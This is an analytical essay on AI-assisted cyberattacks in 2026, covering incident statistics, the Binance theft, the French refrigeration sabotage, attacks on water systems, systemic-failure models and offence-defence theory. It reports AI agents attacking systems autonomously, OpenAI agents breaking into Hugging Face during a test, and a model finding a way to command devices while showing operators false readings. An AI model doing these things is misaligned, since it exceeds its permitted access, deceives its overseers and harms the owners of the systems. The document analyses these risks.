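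The events have little in common, although the name suggests one wave of attacks with one cause. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, while Wilson describes the freezer attacks as low-tech. For most of the others, AI involvement is only suspected, mainly because of their timing.

A survey by the news agency Reuters is better evidence of a general increase. Reuters asked 16 companies that respond to break-ins, make technology or sell insurance how October had compared with earlier months. Many reported increases of 30% to 100%. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries the results, which include these:

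| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
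| Sophos | Incidents | Level with October 2025, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Level with October 2025 |

The largest increase in the table is in calls for help, but calls can multiply even if the number of victims doesn't. Suppose 100 companies suffer a break-in each month. If each hires the first response firm it rings, the firms receive 100 calls. If half the firms are full and victims ring them in random order, each victim makes two calls on average, and the firms receive 200 calls about the same 100 break-ins. This probably happened to some extent in October. On the 29th, Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims in a day as it had between January and June.

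The PHP emergency may also have raised the figures. Many owners checked their servers for intruders that month who would not otherwise have looked, and some must have found break-ins that were weeks or months old. The companies also sell help against attacks, so they benefit when customers worry.

None of this easily explains why Kroll and Booz Allen Hamilton, which counted incidents rather than calls, had far more work than a year earlier, so October probably did bring more break-ins. It is less certain how much more serious they were. Rapid7 saw mostly low-level intrusions, and Beek was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. At Sophos the number of incidents stayed the same, but each took about 23% more paid work. One month is also too short to show whether the change will last, although Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Reuters that the usual lulls between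 busy periods had stopped.

### What part did AI play?

The first zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI became public in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hampered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

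Google inferred AI's involvement in this case from indirect evidence. It had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, partly because the exploit code looked like a model's work, with long explanatory notes, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the vulnerable program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and older tools usually miss. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't confirm it.

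Three months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group had mainly described attackers using AI to be more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By autumn, several organisations were reporting campaigns in which AI agents carried out much of an intrusion.

The best-documented example is the August campaign against the printing software PaperCut. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in one case the attacker took full control of a company's network within minutes of first getting in. The security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI hacking framework that attackers had used since at least August against banks, hospitals,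 factories and telecommunications companies. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reports that intruders using ARTEX had gained privileged access to company networks in under three hours.

In these three cases investigators have confirmed that attackers used AI, but not how much of the work people did. People may have chosen the targets, corrected the agents or taken over at the difficult points. The phrase "supported by AI agents" can describe anything from a campaign that ran unattended overnight to one in which agents did only the scanning.

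In November Google described what it considered the first attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. Google had discovered an attacker's server left open to the internet. The server held a set of AI agents, running on the attacker's privately operated models, that turned patches into exploits and attacked systems that lacked the fix. Google inferred from the activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The tool's design is confirmed, while its ability to work unaided is Google's inference. Rediff's account names no victim and mentions no damage, so it is unknown whether any of the attacks succeeded.

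In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google's discovery suggests that fully automated attacks of a less advanced kind arrived within eighteen months of that forecast. It doesn't clearly refute the forecast, because a system that attacks ordinary websites in this way may be fully automated without being advanced.

AI-written exploits also fail often. Google reports a growing number that are claimed to work but don't, and security teams waste time testing them. Many of the public PHP exploits had the same problem.

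### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the previous record, the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft too, though IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI did not establish exactly how the thieves got in. North Korea has denied such thefts in the past.

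Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) summarises Binance's own account, given on 3 November. In June an employee who wanted to install an AI programming tool downloaded a tampered installation file. Security systems detected this, but by then the attackers had learned which employees looked after the exchange's wallets. In September they posed as employers, interviewed a Binance developer for a fake job, and persuaded him to download a test project containing malicious code. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two more engineers. Nine days later they got into the service that approves withdrawals and had Binance's own systems send them the money.

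On 30 October, the day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said there was no evidence of AI involvement. Binance's later preliminary report says the thieves used one of the company's own AI tools as a way in. Nobody has shown that AI found a flaw for them, and the steps Binance has described depend mainly on deception and stolen access. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Cyber Heist* reports that the analytics company Chainalysis inferred automation from the thousands of transactions that followed, but ordinary scripts can also produce transactions in those numbers.

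Large-scale theft evidently doesn't depend on a supply of new flaws. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, the year North Korean hackers stole from Bybit. They tricked Bybit's chief executive into approving what looked like a routine transaction.

The case also shows how much one event can distort a year's losses. The analytics company TRM Labs estimates that North Korean hackers stole $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2026 through October, according to Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*. Without Binance, the figure is about $1.1 billion, less than they took from Bybit alone the year before. A chart of annual losses would suggest a sharp rise in cybercrime, but it would have shown a decline if one developer had turned down a job interview.

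### From a break-in to a profit

Besides breaking in, criminals have to choose a victim who can pay, negotiate with them, move the money where nobody can seize it, and stay out of prison. AI has so far made the technical part much easier but has had less effect on the rest.

The Binance thieves had to move the stolen money before anyone could stop them, and Binance and other companies froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, or 45%. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of ordinary money, can block the ones a thief holds, so the thieves hurried to exchange theirs for ether, which no company can block in the same way. TRM Labs estimated that within a day they controlled $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, less than the amount frozen or intercepted.

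Extortion takes even more human attention. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's computers and demands money to release them. When the company tried to pay, the criminals asked it to wait because they were too busy. This is one executive's story, but it illustrates a limit that would remain if AI sped up only the break-ins. Suppose a gang has enough negotiators for 50 victims a week, and its break-ins rise from 20 a week to 500. Its paying victims can rise only from 20 to 50 a week. The shortage of negotiators limits the damage less than it limits the gang's income, because the other 450 victims may still have locked computers and nobody to pay.

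### Why small targets become worth attacking

Cheap break-ins also change which victims are profitable to attack. If an attempt costs $2,000 in skilled labour and one in twenty ends in a payment, the gang spends $40,000 on attempts for each victim who pays. If negotiation, laundering and the risk of arrest add $3,000 per paying victim, the gang loses money on anyone who pays less than $43,000. In general, the smallest payment worth pursuing is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of ending in a payment, plus the cost of collecting.

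| Cost of one attempt | Cost of collecting from one victim | Smallest payment worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $3,000 | $43,000 |
| $50 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Nothing | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $50 | $300 | $1,300 |

The numbers are invented, although $50 is close to the upper end of what an attempt on a simulated network cost in Vals' tests. In the first row, a dental practice that could pay $10,000 is safe because it is too small to be worth attacking. In the second row, it is a profitable target even though its security hasn't changed. Much of small organisations' protection came from the cost of criminals' time, and they may not have known it.

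The third row shows that making break-ins completely free would lower the threshold only a little further. Almost all of the threshold would then be the cost of collecting, so the next large fall would have to come from automating negotiation and laundering, as in the last row. Until then, a gang with 500 victims and 50 negotiators will deal with the richest 50 first, which protects the dental practice from extortion by that gang. New gangs with no rich victims may be less selective.

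Attackers can also make other people pay for their AI. Criminals steal passwords to companies' cloud accounts and use the accounts to run models, or sell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total in some cases. These thieves avoid the problem of collecting money, because they take computing time instead.

### Arrest and retaliation

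Criminals risk arrest when they collect money from an attack, and AI could raise or lower that risk. A criminal who replaces accomplices with AI agents has fewer people who might testify against him. But more attacks leave more evidence, and attackers still make mistakes. Google learned of the autonomous system because its operator left a server open to the internet. It also learned of the May zero-day before the criminals could use it widely. A group protected by its own government has less to fear from the police, which may be one reason North Korea was responsible for about 85% of the cryptocurrency stolen by hackers in 2026, according to TRM Labs.

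States have other reasons for restraint. Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г* (2026) reports that the NCSC believes Russia keeps its cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states. Those states are presumably not trying to cause as much damage as possible, because Britain would have noticed damage on that scale. Fear of retaliation is one likely reason, and a simpler one for spies is that they lose their access once they break something.

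None of these limits applies in the same way to an AI agent that attacks without orders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI was certainly involved, no human had a profit motive or any other motive for the attack, and the prospect of prison could not deter the agents. One case is too few to predict how common these attacks will become, but it means that the incentives of criminals and governments are no longer the only limit on who gets attacked.

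### Familiar methods, faster

Many experienced people think talk of a new era is misplaced. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted by Wilson, said that AI "hasn't come up with new attack paths" or novel exploits, but that attackers can now try more quickly and persistently. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections, which AI has exposed. His agency judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale.

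The record mostly supports what they say about attackers' methods. The four common ways into large organisations are all old, and the Binance thieves' plan would have needed little explanation in 2015. The May exploit is a partial exception to Meyers's claim because the product's maker didn't know about the flaw, but the flaw came from a familiar kind of mistake.

Horne doesn't find this reassuring, however. He also warned that attackers can now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was unimaginable until recently. For years, weaknesses such as a bad password on an old server often went unexploited because skilled attackers were scarce. The economist Noah Smith, whom Wilson also quotes, similarly argues that a would-be criminal no longer needs a state's resources or even the ability to write code. Wilson nevertheless sees no radical change so far in how much damage a hacker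 can do, although more people can now do it.

Rapid7's figures show low-level intrusions rising sharply while severe ones stay level, as one would expect if this is right. The figures would also fit if smaller payments had become worth pursuing, because the first new victims would be small organisations with weak defences. But data from one company's customers is weak evidence for either explanation, and severe attacks may simply take longer to prepare. Preparations for the Binance theft, for example, began in June.

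The NCSC considers it very likely that by 2028 somebody will attack British critical infrastructure with ransomware that AI helped to create, according to Fakti.bg. It expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and extend techniques they already know. Most of the defences against those techniques are also old, including installing updates promptly, using strong login checks and dividing networks so that one stolen account doesn't give access to everything. Organisations that put off this work because attackers had ignored them now have much less time to do it.

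## Could many breaches become a breakdown of essential services?

When a ransomware gang locks one company's computers, the rest of the economy usually absorbs the loss. Customers buy from a competitor, and repair firms have people to send. A failure is systemic when these remedies stop working, either because too many organisations fail at once or because the others depend on the one that failed. Four conditions can turn many breaches into a failure of this kind:

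- Many organisations rely on the same component, such as an operating system, a supplier or a type of controller.
- The damage spreads automatically, so an attacker doesn't have to work on each victim.
- One service needs another, as card payments need telephone networks and telephone networks need electricity.
- Damage arrives faster than people can repair it.

### A hundred separate failures or one shared failure

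Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance of losing their computers in any year, and each loss costs $1 million. The average total cost is $5 million a year, whether the losses happen independently or the companies all run the same program and lose their computers together.

| | Independent failures | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.6% | 95% |
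| Chance that more than ten companies fail | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 5% |

Companies that share a program may go twenty years without trouble and then all need help in the same week, whereas independent failures add up to about the same loss every year, which companies can save for.

That matters because help is limited. Suppose each company loses $1 million for every week its computers are down, and the available specialists can restore ten companies a week. Scattered failures still last about a week each. After a shared failure, the first ten companies recover after one week and the last ten after ten weeks. The average wait is 5.5 weeks, so the event costs $550 million instead of $100 million. The shared program's average annual cost rises to $27.5 million, although it fails no more often than before. If the specialists also can't work until the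 telephone company recovers, every company waits even longer.

Owners often don't know which components they share. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a study of ten versions of the software that lets devices communicate over a network, which manufacturers build into factory machines, medical devices and network equipment. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude models to help find 66 previously unknown flaws in this software. Using the models cost at most about $2,300, not counting the work of building the search system. Some of the affected products no longer have a maker who could fix them. The system found only 33 of 82 known flaws, so many others may remain. An attacker would still have to reach each device, and one flaw wouldn't necessarily have the same effect on all of them.

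### Two worms and a faulty update

The best evidence on shared failures comes from three cases that happened before AI could find many flaws. Two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, were worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. The third was an accident in which the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update.

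| | WannaCry, May 2017 | NotPetya, June 2017 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Ukraine, and international companies with offices there | About 8.5 million Windows computers |
| Estimated cost | Up to $4 billion | More than $10 billion | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone |
| Recovery | England's health service ended its emergency response after a week | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days | About 97% of computers were back within six days |
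| Why the damage stopped | A researcher triggered an off switch in the worm | The worm ran out of connected computers | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes |

The cost estimates come from the risk-modelling company Cyence for WannaCry, the White House for NotPetya and the insurance company Parametrix for the CrowdStrike outage. The estimates cover different kinds of loss, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

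WannaCry used an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency, then stolen and published. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many owners hadn't installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts, including some that weren't infected but disconnected their computers as a precaution. Patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. The government later put the health service's costs at £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems after the attack.

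The worm stopped spreading because Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address that it was trying to contact. The worm shut itself down if it got a response from that address. Hutchins hadn't known that registering the address would stop the worm, so we can't count on stopping the next one the same way.

NotPetya started in a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It used the same stolen exploit, but also collected passwords from infected computers, which let it enter others that had the patch. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It recovered the directory that controls who may log in to its network from the only surviving copy, on a computer in its Ghana office that a power cut had happened to disconnect. NotPetya had no off switch, but its reach was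 limited because it spread mostly within networks it had already entered instead of searching the whole internet.

CrowdStrike's mistake shows that repair can take much longer than damage. The company corrected its update in little more than an hour, but computers that crashed on starting couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up with the changes. Other large US airlines recovered sooner. The faulty update had reached fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

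In each of these cases a shared component failed and people repaired it slowly, and in two of them the damage also spread automatically. None caused a lasting breakdown, because the people doing the repairs could still rely on electricity, telephones and most suppliers.

### Warm refrigerators

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers did a great deal of physical damage in France without using a worm. They took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), and shops had to throw away their fresh and frozen food. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* reports that there were at least 15 fires and that the attack also hit butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories.

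Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) estimates that the sabotage of refrigeration systems caused several tens of millions of euros in food losses. If that means €20 million to €90 million, the average site lost roughly €30,000 to €130,000. A small butcher might go out of business after such a loss, but France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so at least 93% of them were unaffected and customers could shop elsewhere.

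The attackers apparently didn't need a new flaw. The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026) reports that Vincent Strubel, head of France's cybersecurity agency, blamed weak passwords and controllers connected directly to the internet. The security company Claroty had found 2,765 exposed controllers of one model, made by the Danish company Danfoss, and had reported several flaws in it. Claroty's *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* says Danfoss had released a fix. But owners can't always install such fixes quickly, because the equipment runs day and night and they first have to test and schedule each update. Information Age's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia* compares the case with a nationwide outage at the telephone company Telstra in July 2026. Telstra had left a patch uninstalled for six years.

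Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* reports that a technician at one supermarket saw several settings change every second. That speed suggests automation, but an ordinary script could achieve it. Claroty's chief technology officer thought the attack was deliberate but not sophisticated.

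Claroty then tested how much AI could help by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range commercial model, the Danfoss controller's software and references to the known flaws. The researchers gained full control of a controller in their laboratory in 28 minutes, for about $6 in model use. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* (2026) notes that the model followed a false lead at one point, and the researchers had to redirect it and give it a better tool. The test therefore shows that AI can make known flaws cheap to exploit when a skilled person helps. It doesn't show that a novice could have done it, or that the model would have found the flaws itself.

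The $6 figure is not a typical price for attacking machinery, because other industrial equipment has been harder to exploit. When Forescout used AI to adapt an exploit from one industrial controller to another, the final stage alone cost more than $500 and needed a lot of help from researchers. An attempt to go further left the controller permanently unusable, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

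A second wave began on 2 November and reached businesses in at least 11 European countries. France has blamed Iran for the October attack, but Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) notes that the official French report doesn't cover the November wave. Most of the damage was again local. The Swedish chain ICA had trouble at 23 stores, and eight had to discard food, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. All 23 had connected their equipment outside the chain's central network, and the attack didn't affect that network.

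The most dangerous attacks that week were on French blood banks, because a hospital that runs out of a rare blood type may have no replacement, while supermarkets can order more food within days. The attackers tried to heat the blood banks' refrigerators too, but staff moved some of the blood to other cold storage before it spoiled.

Judged by the four conditions, the refrigeration attacks were many separate losses on the same night. The shops shared a weakness, but the damage didn't spread from one to the next, and few other services depended on any one of them. An attack on the warehouses that supply hundreds of shops could be worse even if it reached far fewer refrigerators.

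### Water, power and payments

Among essential services, water has the best-documented disruption by attackers. On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). The treatment plant in the town of Braham went offline for nearly two hours, and the town asked residents to use less water. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that other towns switched to manual control and that drinking water remained safe. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, which all kept operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

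Other attacks went further. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months, disruptions at water utilities in at least seven American states caused flooding and loss of pressure, and that attackers stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Investigators have not publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The attacks on water systems happened close together, but a town's water supply rarely depends on the next town's, so the disruptions in thirty places didn't cause a wider breakdown.

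Payments and benefits are more centralised, so a failure could affect millions of people at once. Defenders seem to have caused most of the known interruptions in 2026. For example, a Japanese bank and the Dutch government closed some online services during the PHP emergency. A flaw in one shared component can therefore interrupt banking and government services in different countries on the same day, even if no attacker gets in.

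### What keeps a failure from spreading

Manual operation kept water running in Minnesota, and in 2017 it let workers at the Chernobyl nuclear site keep measuring radiation after NotPetya disabled their computers. It works best for short outages in systems that people still remember running by hand. If a utility has twenty pumping stations and one worker can look after two, it needs ten workers on every shift to run them all by hand, or perhaps forty or fifty in total. A utility that automated its stations years ago may employ five. Those five could look after the most important stations for a night but not for a month.

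Operators also have to know when something is wrong. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had advanced AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory, and the models achieved all eight objectives of the test. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the equipment controls in just over 16 minutes. Help Net Security reports that a model also found one gateway connected to fourteen industrial devices, and identified a way to send them commands while showing operators false readings. The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action. The Hacker News reports that real attackers have already falsified displays and disabled alarms in a campaign against American industrial equipment. A plant therefore needs some gauges and safety switches that work without the network.

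Backups let a company restore its data without paying a ransom, but only if the attackers can't reach the copies. Maersk had many connected copies of its directory, and NotPetya destroyed all but one, which happened to be offline. Restoring from backups also takes time, though less for a company that has practised it, and backups can't replace food or blood that spoils during the outage.

Using varied systems makes failures more frequent but limits how many companies each one affects. Suppose the 100 companies from the earlier example split equally among four unrelated programs, each with a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one program fails rises from 5% to about 19%, but a single failure now affects only 25 companies, and specialists restoring ten a week would finish within three weeks. The chance that all four fail in the same year is about one in 160,000. The average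 cost would fall from $27.5 million a year to about $9 million, provided that two programs never fail at the same time.

Dividing a network can also stop a worm. If each infected network infects 1.2 others on average, the outbreak can keep growing until few targets remain. If barriers reduce that to 0.8, an outbreak that starts in one network infects about five in total, on average, before dying out.

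AI could weaken the protection that comes from using different software. WannaCry carried one exploit and failed against any computer that lacked the flaw. An attacking AI agent might find a different way into each network, so its victims wouldn't need to share a program. But searching each network takes time and computing power, and gives defenders more chances to notice. Using different brands also gives little protection if their owners make the same installation mistake. In France, attackers without such an agent affected controllers from at least two manufacturers, because the owners had exposed the controllers to the internet.

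### Losses that nobody can reverse

In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, analyse AI agents that act on behalf of financial companies and examine when recovery is not enough. The views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

Nagaraj and Lee start with a formula that banks use for bad loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount it has lent. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the action can affect, which they call its blast radius.

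Nagaraj and Lee then consider many agents built on the same underlying model. Errors specific to one agent tend to average out across a large group, but errors in the shared model don't. If every agent's loss has variance V and any two losses have correlation r, a standard formula gives the variance of the average loss among n agents as rV + (1 − r)V/n. With a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.28V for ten agents and just over 0.20V for a thousand, and adding more agents can never bring it below 0.20V. They prove a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

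An attacker makes this worse than an accident would. If breaking a shared model takes the same effort however many companies use it, each new user makes it a more valuable target. Companies also invest too little in prevention, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to others.

Their strongest claim is that only prevention works against irreversible losses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a loss that nobody can intercept or undo. The chance of suffering it within thirty years is about 45%, and better monitoring or faster repair doesn't change that. Halving the yearly chance lowers the thirty-year chance to about 26%. Prevention means removing the possibility in advance, for example by not giving an agent the power to make certain payments, or by having fewer companies depend on one model.

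This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that nobody can intercept the harmful action. Real attacks often leave some time between the break-in and the damage. Binance detected the tampered download more than four months before the theft, and the French blood banks had time to move their stock. Detection can prevent an irreversible loss if somebody acts on it in time. Companies can also reverse part of some losses, as they did after the Binance theft.

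Nagaraj and Lee state that their numbers are illustrative, so their model can't be used to estimate how likely a financial collapse is. Its reasoning still helps show where spending on prevention would do the most good. Fast recovery may be the cheaper way to protect office computers, which a company can wipe and restore. Spending more to keep attackers out is justified where an attack could destroy a power transformer, spoil a blood supply or send a payment that nobody can reverse.

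### Do cheap exploits make a vulnerable world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a broader version of this question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't easily forget how to make something.

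His hypothesis, which he doesn't claim is true, is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that need every state's cooperation. People also have many different motives, and a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

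One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Cheap exploits similarly give many people destructive power. Suppose ten million people could attempt a devastating cyberattack and one in a million tries each year. If each of those ten attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years, even though almost everyone is harmless. Open-weight models make the two cases more alike because nobody can withdraw them after release.

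The main argument against the comparison is that cyberattacks do far less damage. The NotPetya attack cost about 0.01% of the world's economic output for 2017. Bostrom's economic threshold would require losing more than half of output every year for over ten years, which is tens of thousands of times as much in total. Companies can also recover by reinstalling software, whereas deaths from a nuclear explosion are permanent. And a patch can be copied to a million computers at almost no cost, while a shelter protects only the people inside it.

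Those who take the comparison seriously can reply that copying a patch is easier than getting it installed, as the PHP emergency showed, and that some industrial devices will never get one. Past losses are also a poor guide to the harm from an attack designed to cause lasting damage. If a software attack physically damaged enough large transformers, replacing them could take many months, and people would die from the loss of water, heating and medical care while they waited.

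But the reply holds only if all four conditions are met at once, over a large area and for a long time. Attackers would have to reach many different power systems, cause damage that engineers couldn't work around, and keep doing so while governments put repairs ahead of everything else. Easily obtained exploits make the first step possible for more people. The 2026 attacks on water and refrigeration show that physical damage is sometimes easy to cause too, but they came nowhere near sustaining it on a national scale.

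So easy-to-obtain exploits fit the part of Bostrom's hypothesis about access much better than the part about devastation. This difference affects what governments should do, because the remedies he discusses for a vulnerable world include constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government, which carry grave dangers. A country whose main problem is slow repair can instead stock spare transformers and train people to run its pumps by hand.

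## Does it make conflict between states more likely?

Engineers can repair the damage from most cyberattacks within days or weeks, but a war that starts over one would do permanent harm. Easier vulnerability discovery could make such a war more likely by making governments feel less safe before anyone has attacked them, and by creating more incidents that they might misread.

### One tool for two purposes

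In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states can threaten each other without wanting to. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A government that fears its neighbour buys tanks. The neighbour can't know why, so it buys tanks too, and both end up poorer and no safer. According to Jervis, the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

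| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell them apart | Most dangerous: even a peaceful state has reason to arm heavily and strike early | States alarm each other, but each can protect itself without threatening others much |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show what they intend, but an aggressor may still win | Safest |

AI vulnerability discovery belongs in the top row, because a country can't easily tell whether another is using it for defense or attack. Suppose country A uses AI to search the software that its banks run. Country B's banks run the same software, so every flaw A finds is also a flaw in B's banks. If A reports all the flaws to the software's makers, both countries become safer. If A keeps ten of them secret, it has ten possible ways into B's banks. B can see A buying computers for the search, but not whether A reports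 what it finds.

Offence and defence are easier to tell apart in later steps. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) gives the examples of adding a second login check, which is purely defensive, and erasing the startup data on a rival's computers, which is purely offensive. He expects offence and defence to look more alike if security work comes to focus on finding flaws and staging test break-ins. They will look even more alike if governments "defend forward", which means breaking into a rival's network to disrupt the attacks it is preparing. The rival will probably see this as an attack.

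### Which arguments does AI change?

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, then asked how better AI would affect each. The arguments most relevant to this question follow.

| Argument | Favours | What AI could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers have to cross | Defence | Strengthen it, by giving small organisations expert help |
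| Defenders can run large models on their own computers, while intruders have to stay unnoticed | Defence | Strengthen it, but only once the attacker is inside the network |
| Attacks take a long time to prepare | Defence | Weaken it, if AI speeds up every slow stage |
| Attackers risk retaliation | Defence | Weaken it if AI hides the attacker, or raise the risk if AI makes mistakes |
| Attackers need only one success | Offence | Strengthen it, though each failed attempt may expose them |
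| Defenders can't risk breaking systems that people use | Offence | Weaken it, if AI can test updates reliably |
| Defenders need more approvals | Offence | Strengthen it, if only the attackers get faster |
| Defenders share the same weak components | Offence | Either, depending on how varied AI-written code is |

AI would hardly affect some of the others. For example, most attacks are illegal whether or not a machine carries them out. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and concludes that cyberspace is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help.

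An attacker needs only one success. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that has found and blocked a million ways into a system, and a weak attacking AI that has found a thousand. If the two search independently, the attacker may still have found one that the defender missed. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, it will have blocked all thousand.

Preparation time matters more to states than to most criminals, because states may want a cyberattack to coincide with a military one. Lohn cites a suggestion that Russia's cyberattacks did little in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because the hackers had too little notice. If AI cut preparation from months to days, a government could add a cyberattack to a sudden invasion, and the victim would have less warning. But one slow stage can delay the whole operation. If an attack has five stages of 30 days each and AI cuts four of them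 to one day each, the attack still takes 34 days.

### Secret flaws that go out of date

Governments keep some flaws secret so they can use them for spying or sabotage. An exploit for a secret flaw can suddenly become useless if somebody else finds the flaw and the target's owner installs a fix. Lohn notes that this pressures states to use their exploits while they still work. Faster rediscovery should increase the pressure, but a state can wait if it can quickly find a replacement.

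The two effects can be compared by the fraction of time the state has a working exploit for a particular target. If an exploit lasts L months on average and takes R months to replace, that fraction is L/(L + R).

| | Average life of an exploit | Time to replace it | Share of time with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6.9 years | 2 years | 78% |
| AI speeds up only rediscovery | 6 months | 2 years | 20% |
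| AI also speeds up replacement | 6 months | 1 month | 86% |

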